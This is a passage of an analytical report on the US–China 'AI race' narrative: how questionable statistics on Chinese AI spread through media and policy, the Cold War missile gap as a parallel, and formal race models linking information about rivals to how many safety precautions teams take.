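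Yujia He and Richard Heeks, who reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war", trace the idea largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses. This reasoning depends only on the beliefs that China is a rival and that AI will matter in war, not on counts of start-ups or papers.

### A thesis that didn't need the number

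Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* was the best-known argument that China would catch up. Lee had led Google China and Microsoft Research Asia before founding the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. He credited China with four strengths: abundant data, hungry entrepreneurs, AI scientists and a helpful government. He also cited the 48 per cent funding figure, but his argument hardly depended on it.

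Lee's best evidence was about how Chinese companies work. Dianping began as a restaurant review site, like the American company Yelp, but built its own delivery business, including the scooter riders. Yelp left most deliveries to restaurants and eventually gave up on delivery. He argued that weak protection of intellectual property forces Chinese firms to build things that are harder to copy than an app.

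Zwetsloot and colleagues admired this part of the book but objected to Lee's inference from commercial success to national supremacy. They answered his description of China as the "Saudi Arabia of data" by quoting the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought big data "overhyped" because many problems don't produce large data sets. Lee also praised the state's investment in new industries. They replied that Samsung alone had put nearly $27 billion into its semiconductor business in 2017, more than twice what China's national chip fund had invested in its first few years. They added that Chinese megaprojects had often moved money from good laboratories to well-connected ones.

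These are strong objections, but most dispute what Lee's facts meant. China did have more internet users than any other country, so no corrected figure could have refuted him. He was also more cautious than his publicity suggested. He wrote that China would "soon match or even overtake" the United States, and in his last chapter he warned against arms-race thinking and compared AI with the early export of steam engines and light bulbs. The Economist's headline, however, was "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail". Zwetsloot and colleagues thought Lee had invited such coverage with his title and tone.

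### Figures in hearings and at the commission

Some figures did reach the people who write budgets. FedScoop's *NSF and congressional leaders fret declining R&D budget* reports that Maria Zuber, then chair of the National Science Board, told a House hearing on fiscal 2019 research funding that China planned to invest a hundred times as much in AI over five years as the United States had invested in 2016.

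Zuber compared five years of Chinese plans with one year of American spending, so the yearly ratio was 20 to one. Even that looks too high if she meant government research. CSET's upper estimate for China in 2018 was $8.4 billion, which at 20 to one would put American spending at $420 million. The American government planned to spend more than twice that on civilian AI research alone in fiscal 2020, although its budget had probably grown since 2016. The National Science Board oversees the National Science Foundation, whose budget Congress was considering, so the comparison also supported the foundation's case for funding.

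The NSCAI is a better test of whether figures mattered, because it had two years and a full-time staff. Its staff drafted a memo, *US vs China in AI Research* (2020), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained under freedom of information law. The memo lists six sources published in 2018 or 2019, including Tsinghua University's 2018 report, the AI Index, the Allen Institute's projection of citations and Element AI's count of researchers. The staff found two conclusions that the studies "generally shared", but the government blacked out both before releasing the memo. The memo therefore shows that the commission consulted the popular figures, but not what it learned from them.

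The commission's leaders were careful in public. Schmidt said in November 2019 that the "best and most original papers" still came from the West. He thought China was ahead in facial recognition for surveillance and in financial technology, but not that this put it ahead overall. His deputy, Robert Work, told reporters that the commission had "tried not to have a scorecard". Work wanted to set out what would let America win "regardless of who the competitor is", according to FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*.

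A corrected figure about China can't change advice that is the same whoever the competitor is. The commission's working groups had names such as "Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research", so its members already assumed that America led. To them, a figure would have supported more spending whichever country it put in front, either to protect America's lead or to close the gap with China.

In the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* of NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The sentence contains no number, and by then China's share of start-up funding, one of the best-known figures, was evidence against the claim. The commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Its figures probably helped persuade members of Congress that the matter was urgent, but it is hard to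 believe that better ones would have led the commission to say there was no race.

### How the caveats went missing

Journalists made the final report sound more alarming. The commissioners had written that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States within a decade if current trends did not change. Axios ran the headline *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The headline kept a condition, but dominating a rival is much more than surpassing it, which may mean only a narrow lead.

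A 2018 forecast about total R&D investment became a claim about AI spending and lost its condition. In February the National Science Board expected China to pass the United States in total R&D investment by the end of the year only "if current trends continue". Hurd and Kelly kept the condition in September, but the headline of The Next Web's *China will outspend US on AI research by end of 2018* (2018) dropped it. The article also attributed the forecast to "an earlier congressional report" on federal AI spending. No such report existed, which made the forecast harder to check.

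The claim could become overstated without anyone in this chain lying, because each writer shortened the previous version and cut the qualifications. A forecast with a short deadline also suits a headline better than a statement about ten types of research.

### Corrections make smaller news

China's first place in AI start-up funding made news because it was new, and even a careful report, The Verge's *China Overtakes US in AI Startup Funding* (2018), led with China passing the US. America's return to first place a year later was much less newsworthy because it restored the ranking readers had always assumed.

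Corrections also tend to be late and heavily qualified. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* appeared two years after the CB Insights report. It found that American companies led the world in attracting private investment and called its findings "cause for some optimism". CSET also labelled individual findings with its degree of confidence, in one case "low to moderate", which is good practice but makes them less memorable.

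Nobody seems to have counted how much coverage the original figure and its correction each received, so this explanation rests on examples. One example goes against it, because several large outlets covered CSET's correction of the $70 billion figure for Chinese spending. Yet in 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, gave Congress another comparison between all of China's AI spending and the American government's. The publicity had discredited one number, but people had not learned to recognise the error behind it.

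No published experiment appears to have tested how much ordinary readers' belief in an AI race depends on any figure. Researchers could test this with a survey in which they show people a false figure, correct it for half of them, and ask everyone whether the United States is in a race with China.

### A new number or a new date

The National Science Board's forecast failed, but the warning continued with a later date. According to Flood (2019), in *Does the US Government need to radically up its AI game*, the NSCAI's interim report warned that China could overtake America in R&D spending within the next decade. Twenty-one months earlier, the Board's forecast had put the date at the end of 2018. Few readers would have compared the two documents, so the new forecast could sound as urgent as the old one.

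Sometimes writers switched to a different indicator. By 2025 start-up funding no longer supported the claim that China was winning, because American companies were raising many times as much, so test scores were used instead. Daily Caller News Foundation's *There’s A ‘Deeply Dangerous’ Arms Race Emerging On Global Stage* cited the 2025 AI Index as evidence that the American lead had "all but vanished". The scores had converged, and models are better evidence of ability than funding rounds are. But the index measured answers to exam and programming questions, which provide little evidence about weapons or military budgets, so the headline's claim of an "arms race" needed other support.

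The most durable number from 2017 was the State Council's target year, 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that OpenAI warned the White House in 2025 of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A target for 2030 is much safer to quote than a statistic about last year, because no one can show before then that it has failed.

The definition of winning has also changed. In 2017 the contest was for leadership of the AI industry. According to Transformer, senior officials under President Biden came to see it as a race to AGI, in which the first country to build it might gain a lasting advantage. President Trump's adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". China's share of start-up funding in 2017 is poor evidence about a race to AGI, so correcting that figure gives no reason to doubt that such a race exists.

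### One index, several headlines

In April 2026 Stanford HAI published an AI Index whose tables could support many different headlines. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua chose "China leads in AI publications, patents". The Next Web, a European technology site, focused on the model gap, which it said China had "nearly closed". The newsletter CIW reported in its headline that China had closed the model gap but still trailed America.

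The same report showed America far ahead in private investment and data centres, so an editor could have opened with America's advantage and still reported the figures correctly. American outlets had the same choice a year earlier, when the Daily Caller News Foundation used the index to argue that America's lead was disappearing.

Xinhua wanted to inspire pride and the American outlet wanted to cause alarm, but both needed China to look strong. This may be the main reason so few people promoted corrections. A figure that exaggerates China's position suits Chinese institutions that want credit and Americans who want action, so neither group has much reason to examine it. Tsinghua University's claim that China took 70 per cent of the world's AI funding, for example, was useful in both countries.

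### Who gained

Technology companies used the story most openly when a government threatened to regulate them. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat". He said that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer contrasts this with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when he was courting the Chinese government.

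In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in connection with every proposal, including its call for looser copyright rules for training data.

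Most of these arguments contained no statistic. At one of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. By this reasoning, regulation would make the American industry resemble China's, whichever country was ahead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, found that senators linked American values to unrestricted development after industry witnesses had done so. This order suggests that the witnesses influenced the senators, although some senators had surely distrusted China already.

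AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* goes further and argues that industry-motivated actors have been the main users of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s. This is hard to reconcile with He and Heeks, who stress officials and policy commentators. It also overlooks companies that wanted to calm fears of a race. In 2018 Dean Garfield, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, said that fears of a Chinese edge in AI were "grounded in hysteria". The council, which represents companies like Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has since opposed tighter limits on chip exports. Companies seem to have amplified the arms-race story when a law was coming and played it down when it threatened their sales.

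The story was good for defence contractors' business throughout. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang's company had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp used similar language, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon also benefited, with its request for AI money rising from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

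Investors had their own reasons to keep the arms race narrative going. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply. He then started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that officials in Washington who favour regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China.

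Profiting from a claim doesn't make it false. Aschenbrenner may simply have invested according to what he believed, and a company that sells software to the military would warn about China whether or not China was dangerous. Financial interests explain why so many people kept repeating the story after its evidence had weakened, but not where it came from. The story was also unlikely to disappear when one statistic was corrected, because people who disagreed about policy could both use it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the rivalry to argue for stricter export controls, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its chips to the world.

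### A "dangerous fiction"?

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and it also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, both of which the article names among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. Transformer criticised organisations that shared its funder, which counts in its favour, but that funder has long been concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

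In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that China wants a strong AI industry. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that China has long-term development goals and that American companies are the ones racing to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a similar argument, that the story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

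China's AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, aims to spread AI through existing industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only, and cautiously, that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a national AGI project would probably require. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI.

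This is good evidence that China has no public crash programme. It is weaker evidence about intentions, since a government could keep such a programme secret, and companies with few chips might race harder if they had more. The word "fiction" also fits poorly with Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier work. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the dangers of race rhetoric but said that it also reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's goal of global leadership.

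The 2018 paper and the later criticism both treat the story as potentially self-fulfilling. If China believes that America is racing, it may feel forced to race too, a point *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also makes. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry in a collection of essays from Cambridge. If these sources are right, the story could survive the loss of its early evidence because countries that believe it may act in ways that provide new evidence.

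### The case that the rivalry is real

Many analysts never thought the race depended on the early figures. Each side in this debate thinks the other has fallen for a myth. In January 2026 a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, offered to correct "a few myths" that were pushing American policymakers towards a losing path. The title of the testimony, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), presupposes an arms race.

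Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, offer a version that is easier to test. They count at least five races rather than a single sprint to AGI, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to spread it through the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use. On this view, China could lead one race and trail in another, which would explain the contradictory statistics. But a claim of "at least five" races is also harder to disprove, because a setback in one leaves at least four others.

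China's later progress is the strongest point on this side. Its best public models were far behind in 2023 and are now months behind, and its share of the authors at a leading AI conference more than doubled in three years. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank on technology policy, judged China's system of innovation "much stronger than previously understood". ITIF is promoting a policy, since it wants the government to triple a research tax credit in response, but the evidence of progress in models and research doesn't depend on ITIF's judgment.

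Computing power is the exception. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and AGI. He thinks Chinese developers are competing in other ways, such as making models more efficient and getting them into use.

Some people in both governments certainly believe in the race, as a participant named Edelman said in Brookings' June 2026 discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, although he didn't think this belief drove most American policy. He thought Americans give the idea too much weight "because it's simple". China's progress has made the simple version more convincing. In 2018, a funding figure that depended on one news app was a bad reason to believe that China was catching up, but the belief later turned out to be largely right. Few people who held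 it for that reason would go back and reject the figure.

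## Does better information about a rival make a race safer?

Better information about a rival sometimes makes a race safer, mainly when earlier information made the rivals look closer than they were. The best historical case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it was behind. The news made American leaders more confident in a crisis, but they still went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone. Mathematical models of technology races also give a mixed answer, because in some, rivals who know more about each other take bigger risks.

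### Two hundred missiles, or four

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik in October. A government commission warned of a year of maximum danger, when a surprise attack might leave America unable to strike back.

At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a public discussion among historians and a former intelligence officer, the journalist Fred Kaplan described the commission's warning and the origin of one early estimate. In 1956 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers by 1961, partly because of the planes they had counted at a 1955 air show. Another speaker, the historian Timothy Naftali, said the Soviets had flown the same bombers over the crowd repeatedly. CIA economists then showed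 that Soviet factories could not be making so many bombers. Other analysts decided that the effort must be going into missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500.

By early 1960 the official forecasts were lower but still far too high. The table compares them with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had, using a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

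| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

When the agencies made these forecasts, nobody had identified any Soviet launch sites outside the test range. Analysts worked from test flights and guesses about production. They assumed the output of one factory for the low estimate and two for the high one. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would deploy their first ICBM widely. But it was a poor weapon, with fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long, and the Soviets had decided to build only a few while they developed a better one.

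Politicians then compared two different kinds of figures. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that analysts had mostly projected how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, while the American figure was the number the Pentagon *planned* to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary switched to estimates of what the Soviets would probably build, and several senators suspected a trick.

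John Prados, another historian at the JFK Library, described how Senator Stuart Symington questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about the latest estimate of Soviet missiles. The estimate was about 35, and the United States had 12. Dulles would not discuss it, so Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. The next day, Prados said, the New York Times reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage. The 35 was a forecast for the middle of the year, so the ratio compared a projected Soviet force with the missiles the United States already had.

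### What the cameras found

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the main Soviet test sites but never covered most of the places where missiles might be based. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The flights ended for good after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers.

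A single photograph could prove that a missile site existed, but ruling out hundreds of them required searching nearly every suitable area. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that until satellites had covered the empty parts of Siberia, Air Force generals could still argue the worst case, and John F. Kennedy, who campaigned for president on the missile gap that year, could legitimately side with them.

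In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 operational launchers. On 21 September the agencies cut it to 10 to 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. Even the low end was more than double the true number, but the new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was right.

### Why build a thousand?

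The United States had never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union, but Kennedy had still doubled Minuteman production capacity soon after taking office. On 23 September 1961, two days after the new estimate, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set out his nuclear force plans in *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967*. He wanted more missiles, including another 150 Minutemen in the next year's budget. By the end of 1967, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*, 1,000 Minutemen were on alert.

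According to Kaplan, McNamara was bargaining with his own generals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 Minutemen, the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 and the White House wanted 600. McNamara chose 1,000. When Kennedy asked why, McNamara said it was the lowest number the chiefs would accept. He was also getting rid of bombers and a missile-defence programme, and he could not win every dispute at once. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's top general, had already complained in his *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that cuts below what the services had asked for were "not justified".

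Naftali put more weight on fear of the future. Nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a big programme and being ahead in four years. The corrected estimate still gave ample reason for this fear, because analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. The satellites had corrected the count for 1961, but the missiles McNamara was ordering would not be ready until later. The Defense Department's 1966 draft memorandum *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* confirms that planners had designed the American programme for a "higher than expected" Soviet force.

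McNamara's own reasons concerned what the missiles were for. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* summarised them for a presidential adviser. McNamara rejected a "minimum deterrence" force, just large enough to punish an attacker, because deterrence might fail and he would then want to hit important military targets. He also rejected a force big enough for a full first strike. This kind of planning depends on the list of targets as well as the number of enemy missiles. *The Missile Gap Flap*, in the magazine Time, made the related argument that counting missiles on each side was "a meaningless drill in arithmetic", because what mattered was whether enough American weapons would survive a surprise attack.

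The three explanations are compatible, since McNamara may well have reached his number by bargaining and then written down the best strategic case for it. In all three, the number of Soviet missiles in 1961 is only a small part of the decision. The missile gap did disappear from official estimates, unlike the old counts of Chinese engineering graduates, which people kept quoting after researchers had corrected them.

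The corrected estimate of Soviet missiles may still have kept the number of Minuteman missiles down. Prados thought it had led the government to cut back the programme. In early 1963 Kennedy repeatedly asked for an official history of the missile gap, and Naftali suspected that he wanted evidence to justify a smaller order. If so, the compromise of 1,000 missiles would have been higher without the satellites. Kaplan pointed out that the chiefs later got their 2,000 in warheads, because 550 of the missiles eventually carried three each.

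It is harder to tell whether the American build-up provoked the Soviet Union. In March 1963, American analysts saw no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*. By the end of 1966, the Soviets were deploying well-protected ICBMs faster than the previous year's forecast. Kaplan thought the American programme might have encouraged them, but acknowledged that others believe they would have done the same anyway.

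### What the correction did change

Officials revised their ideas about what the Soviet Union wanted. They reasoned that if it wasn't building enough missiles for a first strike, it was probably hoping to win in other ways. Naftali traced two changes in early 1962 to this conclusion: a new high-level group on counterinsurgency, and more attention to conventional forces that could fight in poorer countries.

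Kennedy also became harder to frighten. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had given him an ultimatum over Berlin in June 1961, and knowing that America was ahead made it easier to answer firmly. In 1963 intelligence officials told Kennedy that someone could smuggle a nuclear weapon into the United States in a suitcase. He did not put the country on alert because, by Naftali's account, he reasoned that only the Soviet Union could make such a device and that American strength already deterred the Soviets.

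But the government made its discovery public in October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, described the huge size of the American arsenal in a speech to businessmen in Virginia. The speech was really meant for Khrushchev, as Reeves explains in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. Khrushchev had been boasting about his missiles because he had so few and feared that America would take advantage. Naftali argued that Khrushchev felt more threatened once the speech had exposed his bluff, and that he then put pressure on the United States all over the world, which led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962.

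Khrushchev had other reasons for sending missiles to Cuba, as Naftali accepted, so nobody can say how much the speech contributed. Kennedy could have told Khrushchev the truth privately, through a back channel that his brother Robert already used, but the records of the administration's discussions don't show anyone suggesting it. Knowing the truth probably made American leaders safer, but it is much less clear that announcing it did.

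### A race in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, approached the question with a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team in the model has three characteristics:

- Capability is how good the team is at building AI. It is a random number between zero and some maximum.
- The safety level is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). This is the only thing a team chooses.
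- Enmity is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity.

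Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, *L* its lead in capability and *e* the enmity between the teams. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the other team to overtake.

1. To overtake, the laggard needs a safety level just below *s* − *L*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − *L*.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*).
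3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if *s* − *L* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *L* ÷ *e*.

The leader can safely go up to that limit and gains nothing by stopping short of it, so:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Under the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give, if enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 0.2. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4, but its payoff would be the same, and it gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level and payoff of just under 0.5, which beats the 0.45 it would get by letting the leader win.

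### A leader with the wrong number

In the published model, whatever a team knows is true. To show the effect of a mistaken figure, the table extends the model by having the leader apply the formula to a false lead. It uses the same race, with a true lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, and assumes that the other team knows the truth and can respond to the leader's choice.

| What the leader believes | Safety level it chooses | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
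| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is ahead by 0.4 (true) | 0.8 | Leader | 0.2 |
| It is ahead by 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 0.8 |
| It is behind by 0.1 | 0.1 | Leader | 0.9 |
| It is ahead by 0.7 | 1 | Rival | just over 0.4 |

A leader that thinks its lead is only 0.1 drops most of its precautions even though it is comfortably ahead, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The third row is closest to the missile gap, because the Americans were ahead but thought they were behind. It uses a later paper's formula for a laggard's safety level, which multiplies the leader's level by 1 minus enmity. Overconfidence is also dangerous. In the last row, the leader takes every precaution and the rival overtakes it by cutting corners.

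In this example the truth is always safest, but that depends on the lead being fairly large. If the true lead is 0.1 but the leader believes it is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The rival overtakes with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster is just over 0.3. If someone corrects the leader's mistake, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8. An accurate figure makes this race much more dangerous because it reveals how close the race is. That possibility matters for AI now that the best public Chinese models are only months behind the American ones.

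### When knowing less is safer

Armstrong and colleagues are best known for a different finding, that information itself can increase the danger. They compare three situations. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, everyone knows everything. They then average the risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

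| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own. Each team then has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it has little reason to take risks. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones take more risks. When they also know their rivals' strength, teams that are close together drop their precautions to get ahead, while those far apart take fewer risks.

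The last two columns show that teams that know each other's capability are safer than teams that know only their own in the first two rows, but not in every row. According to the paper's abstract, the danger grows the more the teams know about each other. The qualification is in a later section, so someone who reads only the abstract will come away with too simple a rule.

The finding also doesn't mean that people should leave a wrong figure uncorrected. Armstrong and colleagues compare vague but correct beliefs with precise and correct ones. The teams hold no false beliefs in any of the three situations, since a team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the true range it came from. The belief in a missile gap was precise but wrong, so correcting it removed a bias as well as adding information.

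Those two changes can also happen separately. In 1960 an honest analyst could have replaced the forecast of 140 to 200 missiles with "anything from a handful to 200", which would have been less biased but also less precise. CSET similarly answered the $70 billion figure for Chinese AI spending with a wide and heavily qualified range. By contrast, a spy who steals a rival's true test results adds precision even if nobody's earlier belief was wrong.

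### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model to include it. They give each side a chance of winning that depends on the difference in scores:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × (A's score − B's score)))

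The formula has the same shape as Arena's formula for chatbot ratings. The number *m* measures the race's "decisiveness". When *m* is zero, luck alone decides the winner, and as *m* grows, a small lead becomes more and more certain to win. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level is again lead divided by enmity, which is a useful check on the earlier result.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is only tempting if it is likely to work. As in the earlier model, states that know nobody's capability, not even their own, are never worse off than states that know only their own. Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities or only their own depends on how decisive the race is. When luck matters a lot, knowing each other's is safer, because a state that sees it is far behind stops competing and one that is close gains little by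 taking risks. When a small lead settles the race, that knowledge can make it more dangerous.

In the authors' main example, with enmity at 0.9, the order changes when decisiveness reaches 6, the value at which a side whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time. Openness may add only a little risk, though. If the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49.5 per cent chance of disaster for this example whether knowledge is private or public.

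Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser's carelessness can cause harm, as it could if both sides run dangerous tests along the way. This raises the risk in every case. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

One of the paper's historical examples is the missile race. The Americans could not see Soviet capabilities, believed they were behind and pursued a risky build-up, which the Soviets might have prevented by credibly revealing what they had. The example fits the paper's model awkwardly. Nearly all of the build-up came after the United States learned of its mistake in 1961. By the paper's own figures, it had 40 missiles that year and over 1,000 by 1965. The American belief was also false, while beliefs in the model are only incomplete. And the model is about how carefully a country handles its missiles, for which the number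 it builds is a poor measure.

The atomic bomb is a better example. In 1939 and 1940, when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical, physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. Once success looked likely, the Americans began to work fast and in secret. Albert Einstein said later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, so this was also a case of an overestimated rival. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious, so better information about the rival again didn't stop the work.

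### Objections to the models

In both models, the contest ends when one side wins and uses the technology. The missile race had no such end, because each side could keep building for decades and a country that was behind could still deter an attack. If AI is several contests at once, as Kahl and Mitre argue, a country can be far ahead in one and close to its rival in another, so there is no single lead to divide by enmity.

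The model also treats enmity as fixed, although it can change with what rivals learn about each other and how they learn it. With a lead of 0.4, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 would let the leader take every precaution, while raising it to 0.8 would cut the safety level to 0.5. If Gilpatric's speech made Khrushchev more hostile, its effect on enmity may have mattered more than the facts it contained. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can make this harder.

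The players can't make deals, either. *The IAEA Solution* describes a model in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it. In a model like this, information also helps each side check whether the other is keeping its promise. Neither of the two race models includes that benefit, so both may make openness look worse than it is.

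Even the effect of a large lead depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a bigger lead never increases the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, as finding that a bigger lead reduces risk between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones. If relations with China were bad enough, an official using the two models would reach opposite decisions about whether to publish an accurate estimate of the American lead.

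The missile gap suggests a further objection, which is that a government consists of several players who may hold different beliefs. In August 1960 the American agencies gave three forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963 (200, 400 and 700) and attached 36 dissenting footnotes. The highest forecast came from the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large American missile force. Kaplan said CIA analysts also hesitated to accept a small Soviet force, because it contradicted what everyone believed about Soviet aims. In September 1961, with satellite photographs available, the other agencies agreed on 10 to 25 launchers, but the head of Air Force intelligence put the number at about 50.

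## Would better figures have changed policy on competition and safety?

Better figures would have changed few of the main American decisions on AI, just as McNamara cancelled few missiles after the satellite photographs of 1961. In five disputes between 2022 and 2026, the winning side often cited no figure about China, or cited one that its argument didn't need. Figures mattered more for the details of policy, such as which chips to restrict.

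### The chip controls of October 2022

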